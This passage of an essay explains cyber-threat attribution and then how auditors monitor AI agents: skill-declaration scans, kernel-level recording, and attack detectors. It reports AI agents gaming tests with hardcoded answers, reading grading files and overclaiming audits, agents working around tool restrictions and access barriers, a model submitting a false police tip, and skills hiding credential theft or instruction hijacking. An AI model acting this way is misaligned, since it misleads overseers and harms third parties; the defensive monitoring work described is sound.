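A defender who finds traces of ARTEX learns which framework the intruder ran but not who the intruder was, since several groups may run the same one. Analysts usually start with the easier question of whether the same people carried out two intrusions, and they name those people later, if at all.

### Grouping intrusions

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) provided the standard framework for such comparisons. It treats each step of an attack as an event in which an adversary uses a capability (such as a malicious program) over infrastructure (such as a server) against a victim. These four features are the corners of the diamond, and an analyst who knows one tries to work out the others from it.

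Suppose a company discovers the archive script from the first section. The company is the victim, the script is the capability, the server that received the documents is the infrastructure, and the adversary is unknown. If the analyst learns that computers at a second company contacted the same server, that company is a second victim. Any other malware on those computers is another capability to look for at the first company.

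Caltagirone and colleagues call the ordered events of one attack a thread, and a set of similar events or threads an activity group. The analyst chooses and weights the features to compare according to the question. For example, features that show whether two attacks had the same operator won't always show whether two programs had the same author.

Caltagirone and colleagues give an example in which threads belong together if they follow the same three-step process and share an IP address and a file hash. If a model wrote a new file for every victim, this rule would put each thread in its own group, even if all the stolen data went to one server. The analyst could drop the hash and still compare processes, which Caltagirone and colleagues consider especially useful against adversaries who often change their tools and servers.

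Under looser rules, two unrelated attackers who use the same public tool or hosting company may end up in one group. The error then spreads because analysts compare new events with the mixed group.

### From a cluster to a name

Mandiant, now part of Google, gives each new cluster a number with the prefix UNC, for "uncategorized". *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution* (Collier and Ronis, 2023) describes three levels of attribution. The tactical level links related indicators, such as addresses and domains. The operational level describes the people behind them, for example as organized criminals with sophisticated tools. The strategic level identifies a person, an organization or a sponsoring state.

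In 2020, attackers hid a backdoor in an update to SolarWinds' network-monitoring software. Mandiant soon published details about the attackers under the label UNC2452, and many months later it merged UNC2452 with APT29, a group run by Russia's foreign intelligence service. In the meantime, defenders could search for the backdoor without knowing who had written it.

Other companies also put a stage between clustering and naming. Unit 42 moves from activity clusters to temporary groups to named actors, and scores each piece of evidence for reliability and credibility. Hilt, in *Threat Attribution Framework*, describes a similar temporary stage at Trend Micro. Google's *Suspected Attribution* grades the link between a cluster and a known group as confirmed, suspected or possible, where "possible" means low confidence.

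Collier and Ronis also separate confidence from specificity. An analyst may be sure that a Russian state sponsor was behind an attack but much less sure which Russian group carried it out. They say that merging clusters too readily can do lasting damage, as with "Winnti", a name that gradually lost meaning as companies grouped activity under it inconsistently.

Many defenders need only tactical attribution, because their goal is to detect and block the activity. Governments need strategic attribution if they intend to impose sanctions or bring charges, so they have the most to lose from a mistake.

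### How far techniques narrow the field

Strom and colleagues advise against attributing an attack based on ATT&CK techniques alone because many groups share them. The same passage, quoted in *The Adversary's Taxonomy* (2025), adds that attribution involves every part of the Diamond Model. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* also recommends the Diamond Model for clustering intrusions, with techniques as one input.

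Trend Micro's *Using MITRE ATT&CK to Identify an APT Attack* describes an intrusion whose techniques matched both APT32, which researchers usually link to Vietnam, and APT3, which they link to China. A few techniques matched neither group. Trend Micro then examined the attackers' tools and the connections between them.

A common technique does little to identify the attacker. Suppose the attacker is one of the 182 groups in ATT&CK and, to use an invented figure, half of all groups use each technique the analyst observes.

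| Evidence | Groups that share it | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 182 |
| First technique | half | 91 |
| Second technique | half | about 46 |
| Third technique | half | about 23 |
| A certificate seen with one group | one | 1 |

At this rate, the analyst would need eight independent techniques to narrow the candidates to a single group. A TLS certificate, which a server presents to prove its identity in an encrypted connection, can identify the group by itself if only one group has ever used it. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) lists certificates, domain registrations and hosting providers among the evidence that analysts connect to known groups.

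The most common techniques are each used by about half of all groups. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025), in *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, counted techniques among the 152 groups in a 2024 version of ATT&CK. The most common was getting a user to open a malicious file, which 79 groups had done. Sending a malicious attachment by email came third, with 72 groups.

The assumption of independence is much less realistic. If these two techniques were independent, about 37 groups would use both ($79 \times 72 / 152$). Saha and colleagues report an overlap that works out to about 70 groups. The overlap is this large because the attachment is usually the malicious file. Once an analyst has seen the first technique, seeing the second rules out only about nine more groups.

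The calculation also assumes that each group's profile is complete. If the real attacker's profile lists only 80% of the techniques the group uses, three observed techniques would all appear in it only about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). An analyst who ruled out every group without a full match would therefore rule out the real attacker in about half of cases.

ATT&CK's group profiles have gaps. Saha and colleagues searched for explicit technique numbers in the reports that MITRE cites and found 470 different ones in just 122 reports. ATT&CK linked only 451 techniques to any of its groups.

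### Evidence that belongs to one group

A technique that only one group uses would identify that group, so Saha and colleagues counted how many groups have one. They also counted how many groups use software or exploit a vulnerability that no other group does, and then repeated the count after adding Malpedia, a much larger public catalog of malware and threat groups.

| What only this group has used | ATT&CK alone (152 groups) | ATT&CK and Malpedia (807 groups) |
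|---|---|---|
| A technique | 34% | 6% |
| Software | 73% | 26% |
| A vulnerability | 32% | 15% |
| Any of these, with techniques added from reports | 84% | 36% |

The figures in the right-hand column are low partly because many of the 807 groups have almost no recorded information. Some of the techniques counted as unique to one group may not be. For example, APT28 was the only group with an entry for network denial of service, a common attack that floods a target with traffic. Saha and colleagues suspect this reflects gaps in the records more than anything special about APT28.

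Far more groups can be identified by their software than by their techniques. Saha and colleagues count software as part of a group's behavior, but a program's name is an artifact, so their results support using artifacts to identify adversaries. They left out anything that ATT&CK classes as a tool, since other groups could easily adopt it.

Generated code would distort these figures. A script that a model writes for one victim would count as software unique to one group, but it can't link that group to its next intrusion. Evidence is useful for attribution only if it's rare among other attackers and recurs in the group's own attacks. A carrier program or an embedded prompt may still meet both conditions.

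### Certificates that attackers replace, copy or plant

The certificate left one candidate in the table because of the assumption that no other group would ever use it. Suppose techniques have narrowed the field to 23 equally likely groups, and one of them, group X, reuses a particular certificate in 20% of its intrusions. Any of the other 22 groups might also leave the certificate behind, after taking over X's server or to mislead investigators.

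| What the analyst finds | How often each other group leaves the certificate | Probability that X did it |
|---|---|---|
| The certificate | never | 100% |
| The certificate | 1 intrusion in 1,000 | 90% |
| The certificate | 1 intrusion in 100 | 48% |
| No certificate | 1 intrusion in 1,000 | 3.5% |

In the last row, X may have generated a new certificate, which takes seconds, so the probability falls only slightly, from 4.3% (1 in 23) to 3.5%. A missing artifact therefore does little to clear a suspect. The middle rows show that the analyst's conclusion depends heavily on how often attackers plant evidence, which nobody knows.

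Some artifacts are harder to copy than others. Anyone who connects to a server can copy its certificate, but another server can't complete a connection with the copy unless it also has the matching private key. An analyst who sees a working connection therefore knows that the operator had the key. Prompts have no such protection, so anyone who has read PROMPTSTEAL's prompts could paste them into another program. An API key may be even worse evidence, since two groups could buy the same stolen key.

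Planted evidence is much older than language models. *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (2016) notes that the compilation time stored in a Windows program can suggest when its developers worked. Many samples keep the original time, but an attacker can easily change it. The paper concludes that every step of attribution needs interpretation, and that even several indicators together amount to "a series of intuitions".

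### Experiments on attribution

Kaspersky's *The practical value of cyberthreat attribution* describes two automated methods. One runs a file in a sandbox and compares its techniques with those of known groups. The other looks for code that the file shares with known malware. When a model writes the code from scratch, there is little shared code to find, so the analyst is left with techniques that many groups use.

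Balassone and colleagues provide the most direct recent test of how well techniques identify a group. The match between their agents' techniques and the ATT&CK profiles of the imitated groups was 55 to 80%.

| Group the agent imitated | Techniques observed | In that group's profile |
|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 (80%) |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 (71%) |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 (64%) |
| APT44 | 42 | 25 (60%) |
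| Lazarus Group | 38 | 21 (55%) |

These percentages don't measure attribution accuracy, because attributing an attack requires comparing it with every candidate, and they don't include that comparison. If the APT28 agent's techniques had matched APT41's profile at 75%, an analyst who chose the best match would have blamed APT41.

The test also has leakage, because Balassone and colleagues built each agent's instructions from the group's ATT&CK page and then scored the agent against the same page. The results therefore partly measure how well the model follows instructions. They are still worrying, since anyone can give a model the same instructions, but they don't show that the agents would resemble the groups in ways that ATT&CK leaves out.

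The evidence for attribution from written reports is weaker. Mezzi and colleagues, cited by Balassone and colleagues, found that language models attribute attacks inconsistently and with too much confidence, particularly when they have few labeled examples. A program that attributes attacks by technique must first extract the techniques from the text. One recent extraction method had an F1 score of 0.82, so some techniques are missed or misidentified before attribution begins.

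Leakage is also a serious risk when researchers train a classifier on some reports and test it on others, because several companies often write about the same campaign. If their reports appear in both the training and test sets, the classifier can recognize the campaign from a file name and be scored as correct without having learned to identify the group.

Even copies of the same report are hard to remove. ATT&CK and Malpedia have 522 report addresses in common, but when Saha and colleagues downloaded the reports, only 80 files from the two catalogs had matching hashes. Web pages can change slightly between downloads, for example because of advertisements. Removing duplicates by hash would therefore have missed most of them, just as a defender who relies on hashes misses malware that changes slightly with every copy. A better test would use only later campaigns that are entirely absent from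 the training data.

Even a clean test would measure how often a classifier agrees with the security companies that wrote the reports, since nobody has an independent list of who carried out each attack. If analysts attributed a campaign by its infrastructure, a classifier that uses only techniques is scored against conclusions based on evidence missing from its input.

### Weighting evidence by rarity

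*Adversary Brains* (Evron, 2026) proposes combining artifacts and actions in one signature. An "adversary brain" is a set of links between pairs of things. Some links are facts, such as two domains with the same registrant, and others are actions, such as one program starting another. The combination can be distinctive even if every part is common.

Each link gets a weight based on how rare it is in the defender's own traffic. If a link appears at a rate $p$ in ordinary activity, its weight is

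$$w = -\log_2 p$$

An event that occurs on half of computers each day has a weight of 1, and one that occurs on one in 1,024 has a weight of 10. The same event can therefore have a higher weight at one company than at another. Running PowerShell is routine at a software company but might be a strong sign of an attack at a small law firm.

Some links are required and others are supporting. The brain reports a match if it finds every required link and enough supporting links to reach a threshold, by default 70% of their total weight. For the archive script, the required link might be a script that reads documents and writes an archive. The supporting links and their rates below are invented.

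| Supporting link | Share of computers per day | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Connects to an address from an earlier attack | 1 in 1,024 | 10 |
| Starts a separate program to pack the files | 1 in 16 | 4 |
| Runs outside working hours | 1 in 4 | 2 |

If the first two links match, they contribute 14 of 16 points (88%), and the brain fires. If the attacker moves to a new server, the other two links contribute at most 6 points (38%), and it does not fire. Weighting by rarity favors artifacts because an attacker's old server address is usually rarer than anything the attacker does.

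Evron's answer is to label each link by how quickly it should change, so that short-lived evidence fades. The published program stores these labels but doesn't yet use them for matching. Anyone building a brain can still avoid the problem by leaving addresses out.

Evron reports no detection rate or false-alarm rate on real telemetry (records from a working company's computers). The published tests mostly use synthetic data. In one, a brain based on behavior matched all 99 attacks whose indicators had changed, while one based on an indicator matched only the original attack. That result was almost certain, because the researchers changed the indicators but not the behavior.

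The tests on order are more informative. A rule looking for two common actions matched all 6,000 synthetic records, each covering one computer for one day. A rule looking for three common login-related steps by the same user in the right order matched only five records in a separate set of 6,000. Evron notes that existing rule languages can express nearly the same ordered check.

Evron's signature also has no field for the organization behind an attack, because a system that matched on an attribution would then use it to collect more evidence for the same attribution. This guards against the spread of errors that Caltagirone and colleagues describe.

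### APT1's servers and APT1's habit

Evron's main example of lasting behavior is APT1, whose exposure in February 2013 prompted Bianco's pyramid. Mandiant published more than 3,000 indicators for the group. Three months later, it reported that APT1 had abandoned most of the exposed infrastructure and moved to new servers and tools.

The group's nickname, Comment Crew, comes from its habit of hiding commands in the comments of web pages. Its backdoor, WEBC2, fetched a page and carried out the commands hidden in it. By the time of its report, Mandiant had found over 400 samples of this backdoor, spanning more than six years. Later versions moved the commands from comments to other parts of the page, but the method stayed recognizable. Evron therefore marks the habit as stable and the indicators as short-lived.

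The example is less convincing than it looks because the two observations come from different periods. APT1 dropped its servers after Mandiant's February 2013 report exposed them, but the six years of WEBC2 variants came before the report, when the public didn't know about the habit. To show that the habit was harder to give up than the servers, Evron would need evidence that APT1 kept it after the report.

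The behavior is also hard to observe without recognizing an artifact. A program that fetches a web page looks like ordinary browsing, so Evron's signature applies only after a malware classifier has labeled the program as WEBC2. Evron says it should only help rank alerts, not raise them. Other attackers have also been able to copy the method since Mandiant published it.

Evron checked some later reports for other groups. Of 47 judgments about whether a required link had lasted, 13 counted as evidence either way. In nine the link persisted, and in four the attackers replaced it. Two of those four links involved Microsoft's Azure cloud. Evron had expected the criminal group Scattered Spider to keep them, but it replaced them with techniques against VMware software. These results modestly support the idea that behavior lasts, but the cases are very few, and attackers who stop a habit may disappear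 from the reports.

### Whether attackers who use the same model look alike

Balassone and colleagues conclude that attackers who use the same model will come to resemble one another. All 20 of their agents started with the same techniques, whichever group they were imitating. The researchers say that differences appeared later, and highlight the APT28 agents' logins with stolen password hashes, the APT29 agents' use of DCSync, which tricks a Windows network's main server into handing over password data, and the APT41 agents' capture of passwords through Linux's login system.

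The experiment's own results make even these differences doubtful. Agents imitating APT41, APT44 and Lazarus also logged in with stolen hashes in at least one run. An APT44 agent used DCSync, and an APT28 agent captured passwords through the login system. An analyst who treated any of these three techniques as one group's signature would have misattributed some of the runs.

Much of the resemblance probably comes from the setup. Every agent used the same model and software and started at the edge of the same networks with little information. Real groups often get in by phishing, which played almost no part in these runs. In a preliminary test with different agent software and another network, the patterns for APT28 and APT29 remained distinctive. That is evidence against complete convergence, but it covers only two groups.

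Agents that imitate another country's hackers could fool an analyst who relied on techniques alone. But the agents in these runs didn't use custom malware, and the experiment didn't test whether they could reproduce a group's servers, certificates or choice of victims. An analyst who compared all four corners of the Diamond Model would have noticed that most of the usual evidence for APT29 was missing.

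Reports from the field also point toward convergence, though not mainly because of AI. Trellix's *The CyberThreat Report* (2026), which covers October 2025 to March 2026, finds that state-backed groups, ransomware gangs and activists increasingly use the same methods, which makes early attribution harder. Trellix emphasizes their use of legitimate administrative tools. This finding is its analysts' judgment, and the report doesn't measure how similar the groups have become. Generated code could make groups look more alike. Tihanyi and colleagues could tell which model had written a program, so two groups that use the same model may produce code in the same style.

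AI can also make attackers more distinctive. Trellix describes how APT36, which researchers link to Pakistan, uses AI to mass-produce mediocre malware in uncommon programming languages such as Nim, Zig and Crystal, aiming to overwhelm detection with volume and variety. A list of file hashes would be useless against this approach. But few groups work this way, so the approach could help analysts recognize APT36, at least until another group copies it.

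## Checking AI agents against what they declare

A company that deploys an AI agent for its staff knows which model the agent uses, who installed it and what it is supposed to do, so it has no attribution problem. But it may not know what the agent did. To find out, an auditor can look at artifacts or at behavior, as an analyst classifying an adversary can.

An agent's declared artifacts are its tool list, its permissions and its skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads when a task needs it. An auditor can read all of these before the agent starts. Reading them is a good check on an agent whose only tools look up an order and issue a refund, but a poor one if the agent can also run shell commands, because it can then write a program to do anything its account permits. Permissions still limit what the agent can do, but agents typically run with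 all of their user's privileges.

### Four records of one script

Suppose an employee asks the company's agent to summarize the documents in a folder. The agent writes the archive script from the first section, runs it and then delivers the summary. The auditor could have four records of this:

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's text | "I'll make a backup first" | Whether it did, and where the backup went |
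| The tool call | A command that ran backup.py without errors | Which files the script touched |
| The generated code | Steps that read, pack and send the documents | Whether every step ran, and what any other program it started did |
| The effects | 40 documents read, an archive written, a connection to an outside server | Whether anybody wanted the copy |

The model's text is the easiest record to read and the least reliable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compares what agents told users with the files they had opened. In one security audit, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of 100 files and found none of the four planted flaws. The researchers classed its report as overclaiming. GPT-5.6-luna opened all 100 files and found all four flaws. The researchers chose these examples because they were clear-cut, so they don't show how often agents overclaim.

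Tool calls are more reliable but less detailed than system calls. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) recorded an agent that was checking a bibliography for fake citations. One step appeared in the agent's own log as a few lines of code, but the system calls showed that it connected 35 times to Crossref, a registry of academic publications, to look up seven titles. In a malicious example, the agent's log contained one successful call to a script that supposedly refreshed a cache, while the system calls showed the script opening a private login key and contacting an outside server.

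An auditor who has the generated code can see the upload step in backup.py. But the code might download and run another program, and examining a file without executing it usually misses what such a program does. The script's effects include those of any other program it ran, and they are much the same for versions A, B and C.

An auditor can't tell theft from a nightly backup by effects alone, because both read documents and send out an archive. But unlike a malware analyst, the auditor has a statement of what the agent was for. Summarizing documents requires reading them but not sending them anywhere. Reading them and sending out an archive would be fine if the employee had asked for an off-site backup.

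### Comparing 49,943 skills with their descriptions

Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, made this comparison for a public registry of skills for the agent OpenClaw. The three researchers work at Palo Alto Networks. They drew up a list of 29 capabilities in seven categories, such as reading project files or making web requests. For each skill, they collected the set $D$ of capabilities it declares and the set $A$ of capabilities in its code and instructions. The mismatches go in two directions:

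$$U = A \setminus D \qquad\qquad O = D \setminus A$$

$U$ contains what the skill can do but doesn't declare, and $O$ contains what it declares but never uses. If a skill described as a document summarizer contained the archive script, $D$ would contain reading files, and $A$ would contain reading files, writing files, compressing data and making web requests. The last three would be in $U$, and $O$ would be empty.

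To find $D$, a parser reads the skill's structured fields and a language model reads its description. To find $A$, conventional program analysis examines the code and a model reads the instructions. The model must quote a passage for every capability it reports. A filter discards any claim whose quoted passage isn't in the skill, which removed 5.7% of claims.

The comparison found 250,706 deviations. Wu and colleagues grouped similar ones, set aside about a third that fitted no group, and classified the likely intent behind the remaining 163,754. Fixed rules labeled 45.9% of these, and Claude Opus 4.6 labeled the rest. Together they classed 18.9% as adversarial, most often as credential theft, and 81.1% as non-adversarial, most often as documentation errors. The non-adversarial group includes 8,004 ambiguous cases. Excluding those cases from the total lowers the non-adversarial share to 80.1%.

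An auditor who treated every mismatch as an attack would therefore be wrong about four times out of five. But the 81.1% is too reassuring for an auditor looking for hidden behavior, because it includes declared capabilities that the skill never uses, which are rarely dangerous. Only 99,202 of the grouped deviations were undeclared capabilities. If all the adversarial labels belonged to this group, about 31% of the undeclared capabilities would be adversarial.

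Some of the labels also follow from the rules. The first rule classes any undeclared instruction meant to override or conceal the agent's behavior as hijacking, which is probably the main reason 96% of such deviations were labeled adversarial. Another rule classes access to credentials combined with outgoing traffic as credential theft, but the analysis doesn't record where the traffic goes, so a skill that sends its own key to its own service could be labeled credential theft.

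Two people independently checked 150 deviations without seeing the classifier's output. Among the 122 that both could decide, the evidence supported the claimed capability in 88 to 98%, depending on how their disagreements are resolved. They didn't check the intent labels, so the split between oversight and malice is still the classifier's estimate.

Wu and colleagues defined 36 intent categories before the run. Seven stayed empty, including ransomware, phishing and ad injection. The run also produced three categories that were not on the original list: hidden affiliate income (3 deviations), hidden third-party billing (19) and deceptive promotion (5). These 27 deviations are only 0.016% of the total, but all involve dishonest business practices, which the original list covered less well than ordinary crime. The empty categories are weak evidence that such skills don't exist, since a scan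 of the package would miss ransomware that the skill downloads later.

The list of 29 capabilities had no catch-all category, so a capability that isn't on it adds nothing to the count of deviations. Similarly, Anthropic's study of banned accounts probably missed any action that didn't look like an ATT&CK technique.

Wu and colleagues also used the comparison to detect malicious skills. It caught 93% of 404 malicious skills and flagged 11 of 502 harmless ones. But most of the malicious skills were synthetic, and it caught only 28 of the 44 real ones. One was a presentation editor that declared only file access. An encoded line in its code gave an outsider control of the computer. The language models classified the skill as safe, but a fixed rule that detects encoded data passed to code execution overrode them.

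### Running a skill to see what it adds

Running the skill avoids some of the guesswork. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) runs the same task four times, twice with the skill and twice without. One run in each pair includes a decoy, such as a credential the task doesn't need. SkillSentry ignores any effect that also occurs without the skill, and reports a violation only if a remaining effect was completed and goes beyond the skill's advertised purpose.

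On a benchmark of harmful and legitimate skills, SkillSentry caught 96% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the legitimate ones. Scanners that had a model read the package without running it wrongly flagged 43 to 54% of the legitimate ones. But on another benchmark, one of those scanners did slightly better than SkillSentry overall. SkillSentry also relies on a model to simulate the environment and infer what the advertised purpose requires, so a vague description leaves the model to decide what the skill is allowed to do.

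A skill that passes is only one input to the agent. In the summary's example, the agent wrote the archive script itself, so even a perfect scan of its skills would have found nothing.

### Recording agents from the operating system

Several research groups therefore record what agents do while they work, using the provenance methods that defenders apply to malware. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. It captures the agent's conversation with its model from the encryption software, which handles the text unencrypted, and records the processes, files and connections that follow. It links the two by checking which process started which, whether an action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and whether a file name or address in the response reappears in a system call.

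AgentSpy runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and checks the agent's system calls against fixed rules. The rules cover reading secrets, changing files outside the agent's workspace, running untrusted programs or gaining privileges, and contacting hosts that aren't on the task's list.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks actions that continue after the agent has stopped. It marks every process the agent starts, every file those processes write, and any process that later reads a marked file. If the agent left the archive in a folder and the nightly backup read it hours later, the agent's own log would end with the archive, but Agent-Warden would connect the backup to the agent. It wouldn't record the upload, because it doesn't yet track network connections.

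| System | What it detected | False alarms | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | A planted attack, a repeating error and delays among cooperating agents | Not reported | 0.4–4.9% |
| AgentSpy | 14 of 18 attacks that the agent carried out | None in 32 runs without an attack | No significant difference |
| Agent-Warden | A scripted chain of events, in all 120 runs | Not reported | 0.2–3.5% |

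Recording adds little overhead, so overhead is no reason to avoid it. The evidence for accuracy is much weaker. AgentSight's three results are case studies, and Agent-Warden reconstructed a chain of events that its own developers had written. AgentSpy raised no false alarms in 32 runs, which would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 9% if the runs were independent. They were repeats of five tasks, so the true rate could be higher.

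In all four attacks that AgentSpy missed, the agent added an attacker's address to the settings of a code repository. The change would matter only if somebody later sent code to that address. The rules allow writing inside the workspace, where the change was made. A rule against adding addresses would catch these attacks but would also flag additions that developers had asked for.

Bühler and colleagues also examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed every test, and flagged 16 (18%) for activity unrelated to the task. In six of these, the agent had read the files used to grade it, which a test of the final answer can't reveal. They also counted a web search during the citation check as unrelated because the task hadn't asked for one, though many users would consider that search reasonable.

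Agent-Warden has a different problem with precision. If the nightly backup reads one file the agent wrote, the backup and everything it writes afterward become marked. A marked child process also passes its mark to its parent when it exits, whether or not the parent used its output. Cui and colleagues chose these rules to avoid losing connections, accepting that some will be false.

### Which record catches which attack

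King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, compared the layers on 4,047 agent sessions they collected, some with planted attacks. They gave ten detectors the application records (the prompt, the tool descriptions and the transcript), the system calls, or both. The table shows the average AUC for four of the 12 attack types.

| Attack | Application records | System calls | Both |
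|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing data through a log file | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Planting instructions in retrieved documents | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Reading credentials directly | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The first two rows have simple explanations. The stolen data never appears in the transcript, and the planted text changes what the agent writes without causing unusual system calls. Neither record is enough for every attack, so an auditor who can keep only one has to choose which attacks to miss.

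The comparison may favor system calls somewhat, because King and colleagues counted a session as malicious only if the attack left an expected sign in the records. For 70 of their 141 attack designs, that sign appeared only in the system calls. Three other types of attack left no sign in either record, including messages hidden in the timing of calls or in blank spaces.

Detectors of agent behavior can also rely on artifacts by accident. One detector did well on the main collection but scored only 0.66 on sessions from a different agent. It relied on the number of temporary files, which the first agent's software always created and the second's often didn't. The default rules of Falco, a popular monitoring tool, scored 0.57, barely better than guessing, because they were written for servers. AgentSpy also uses Falco, but with its own rules.

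Other systems build a provenance graph from the agent's tool calls. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes one that tracks where the agent got each value it passes to a tool, such as an email address from the user's request or from a stranger's message. It blocked 94.3% of attempts to hijack an agent through text it read that would otherwise have succeeded. It allowed about 95% of legitimate runs, so a company with 1,000 legitimate runs a day would see about 50 blocked. The agent reports where the values came from, so a hijacked agent could report a false source.

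Interpretation also accounts for the delay and setup work in these checks. *AgentArmor* (2025) describes a system in which a model works out how the steps in a run depend on one another. It took 20.89 seconds in the paper's comparison, about 70% of it spent building the dependency graph. *TraceAegis* (2025) presents a method that learns the normal pattern from past runs. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), this method needs labeled templates for every scenario. That suits an agent with a narrow job better than one that can be asked for anything.

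### The missing reason

None of these records shows why the agent acted. The upload in the archive example might be theft, an unrequested backup, or the result of an instruction hidden in one of the documents, and the system calls would be identical in all three cases. Bühler and colleagues mention an agent at OpenAI that uploaded data to a public website only because it needed a link to cite. AgentSight has a second model read the combined record and suggest an explanation, but Zheng and colleagues didn't measure how often these explanations are right.

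*EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs an agent's shell command only if the agent first states the command's type, such as collecting information or making a lasting change, and a short reason for it. The system then compares the files before and after the command. If a command declared as read-only changed a file, the declaration was false.

One experiment used programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Two open models cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs. In 44 of the 49, the agent disclosed the cheating in its stated reasons. One described replacing a formula with "a hardcoded lookup table of expected values". The file comparison found a mismatch with the declared type in only three runs, and the agent had already disclosed the cheating in all three.

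The comparison found so little partly because of how the agents cheated. In 33 runs they wrote code tailored to the faulty test, using a file-editing tool. The system assigns that tool's type automatically, so the agents made no claim that could be contradicted. The 90% exposure rate therefore measures how openly two models described their cheating when nobody had given them a reason to hide it. Raters judged the reasons only in runs known to involve cheating, so the study doesn't show how often an honest run would look suspicious.

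The archive script would also pass this check. The agent could declare a lasting change and give "back up the documents before editing" as its reason, and the comparison would find a new archive, as expected. Only a record of network connections would show the upload, and even that would show only that the backup left the company. To learn whether the agent had meant to make a backup, the auditor would still have to rely on the agent's own account.

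## Classifying what AI agents did wrong

An auditor who finds an unexplained upload has to name the problem before anyone can count such cases or decide what to fix. Anthropic had to do this for its own models in October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers actions that nobody had intended, some of them on websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. The company sorts the cases into four categories, which rest on different principles:

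| Anthropic's category | What defines it |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | The technique |
| Submitting a sensitive form on a real website | The action |
| Working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee | The barrier the model got past |
| Using URL shorteners to get around limits in its fetch tool | The tool |

These categories overlap, so they fail Howard and Longstaff's test of mutual exclusivity. An agent that exploited a flaw to read data behind a fee would fit both the first and the third, and the fourth looks like a special case of working around a restriction. The overlap would distort a yearly count but matters little for describing a few cases.

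Another description applies across all four categories. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling most of the behaviors forms of "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The term could confuse anyone who also uses ATT&CK, where Persistence is the tactic of keeping access to a computer after a restart or a changed password. An analyst who merged the two vocabularies would group a model that used a URL shortener with malware that starts itself with Windows.

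Anthropic rates the impact as minimal and the behaviors as much less severe than the break-ins it had reported in July and September, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It withheld the names of the organizations and some details, partly at their request, so outsiders can't reclassify most of the cases.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic had been searching its records for unintended actions since the summer. Its September 2026 assessment of four cybersecurity incidents describes the best-documented search, which concerns the break-ins. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which Claude did have internet access. Staff came across these in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organization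 that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in them, from January.

The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe or worse, but this does not rule out smaller cases like the ones in the October report.

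This division of work uses artifacts as leads. A program can match addresses in millions of transcripts with little compute, and a match is only a reason to look more closely. A model then reads the matching transcripts to see what the agent did. The weakness is that the model never reads transcripts the program misses, and the first scan went wrong in the same way, by leaving transcripts out.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

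On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On one page, from the police site PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune, the police learned of this only when Anthropic notified them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found the submission in the site's tip records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

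An auditor could sort this case in four ways:

| Sorted by | Label | What else would get the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Web form | Signing up for a newsletter |
| Action | Gave the police a false statement | A prank by a person |
| Effect | One tip record, marked as spam | Ordinary junk submissions |
| Apparent reason | Carried out an example task it had made up | Many harmless example tasks |

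The tool gives almost no information here. The effect is more informative, but it depended on the site's spam filter as much as on the agent. If the filter had let the tip through, a detective might have spent a day on it, even though the agent would have done the same thing. A company that ranked incidents only by effect would be ranking them partly by luck.

Classifying an incident by the agent's action is most useful for prevention, because a rule can require a person's approval before an agent sends anything to the police. The agent's reason is more useful for finding the cause. If a task lets a model invent things to do on randomly chosen live pages, the model will eventually reach a page where inventing is harmful, which points to the design of the task as well as the model's judgment.

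The case also fits Anthropic's main finding badly. Fortune's account mentions no restriction for Claude to work around, and the task seems to have gone as planned until someone checked the result. In a separate case on an unnamed government website, a model submitted forms "instead of stopping before submission", which sounds like ignoring a limit. Anthropic's category for sensitive forms could include both cases, although the first calls for better instructions and the second for a model that follows its instructions.

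The evidence was also split between the transcript, which shows what Claude typed, and the police, who alone could see what happened to the tip. Recording system calls would have helped little, because a connection to a public website looks the same whether the form contains a lie or a routine question.

### What the existing schemes sort by

Security organizations have published several schemes for classifying what can go wrong with AI agents, and they are organized in different ways. MITRE's ATLAS, like ATT&CK, sorts attacks by the attacker's short-term goal and then by technique. Its agent techniques include stealing data by getting an agent to use its tools.

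Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, also start with the attacker's objectives. They list 19, such as Goal Hijacking and Communication Compromise, which contain 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Each technique's identifier places it under one objective, but Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a technique often serves several. A separate part of the scheme covers 25 categories of harmful content.

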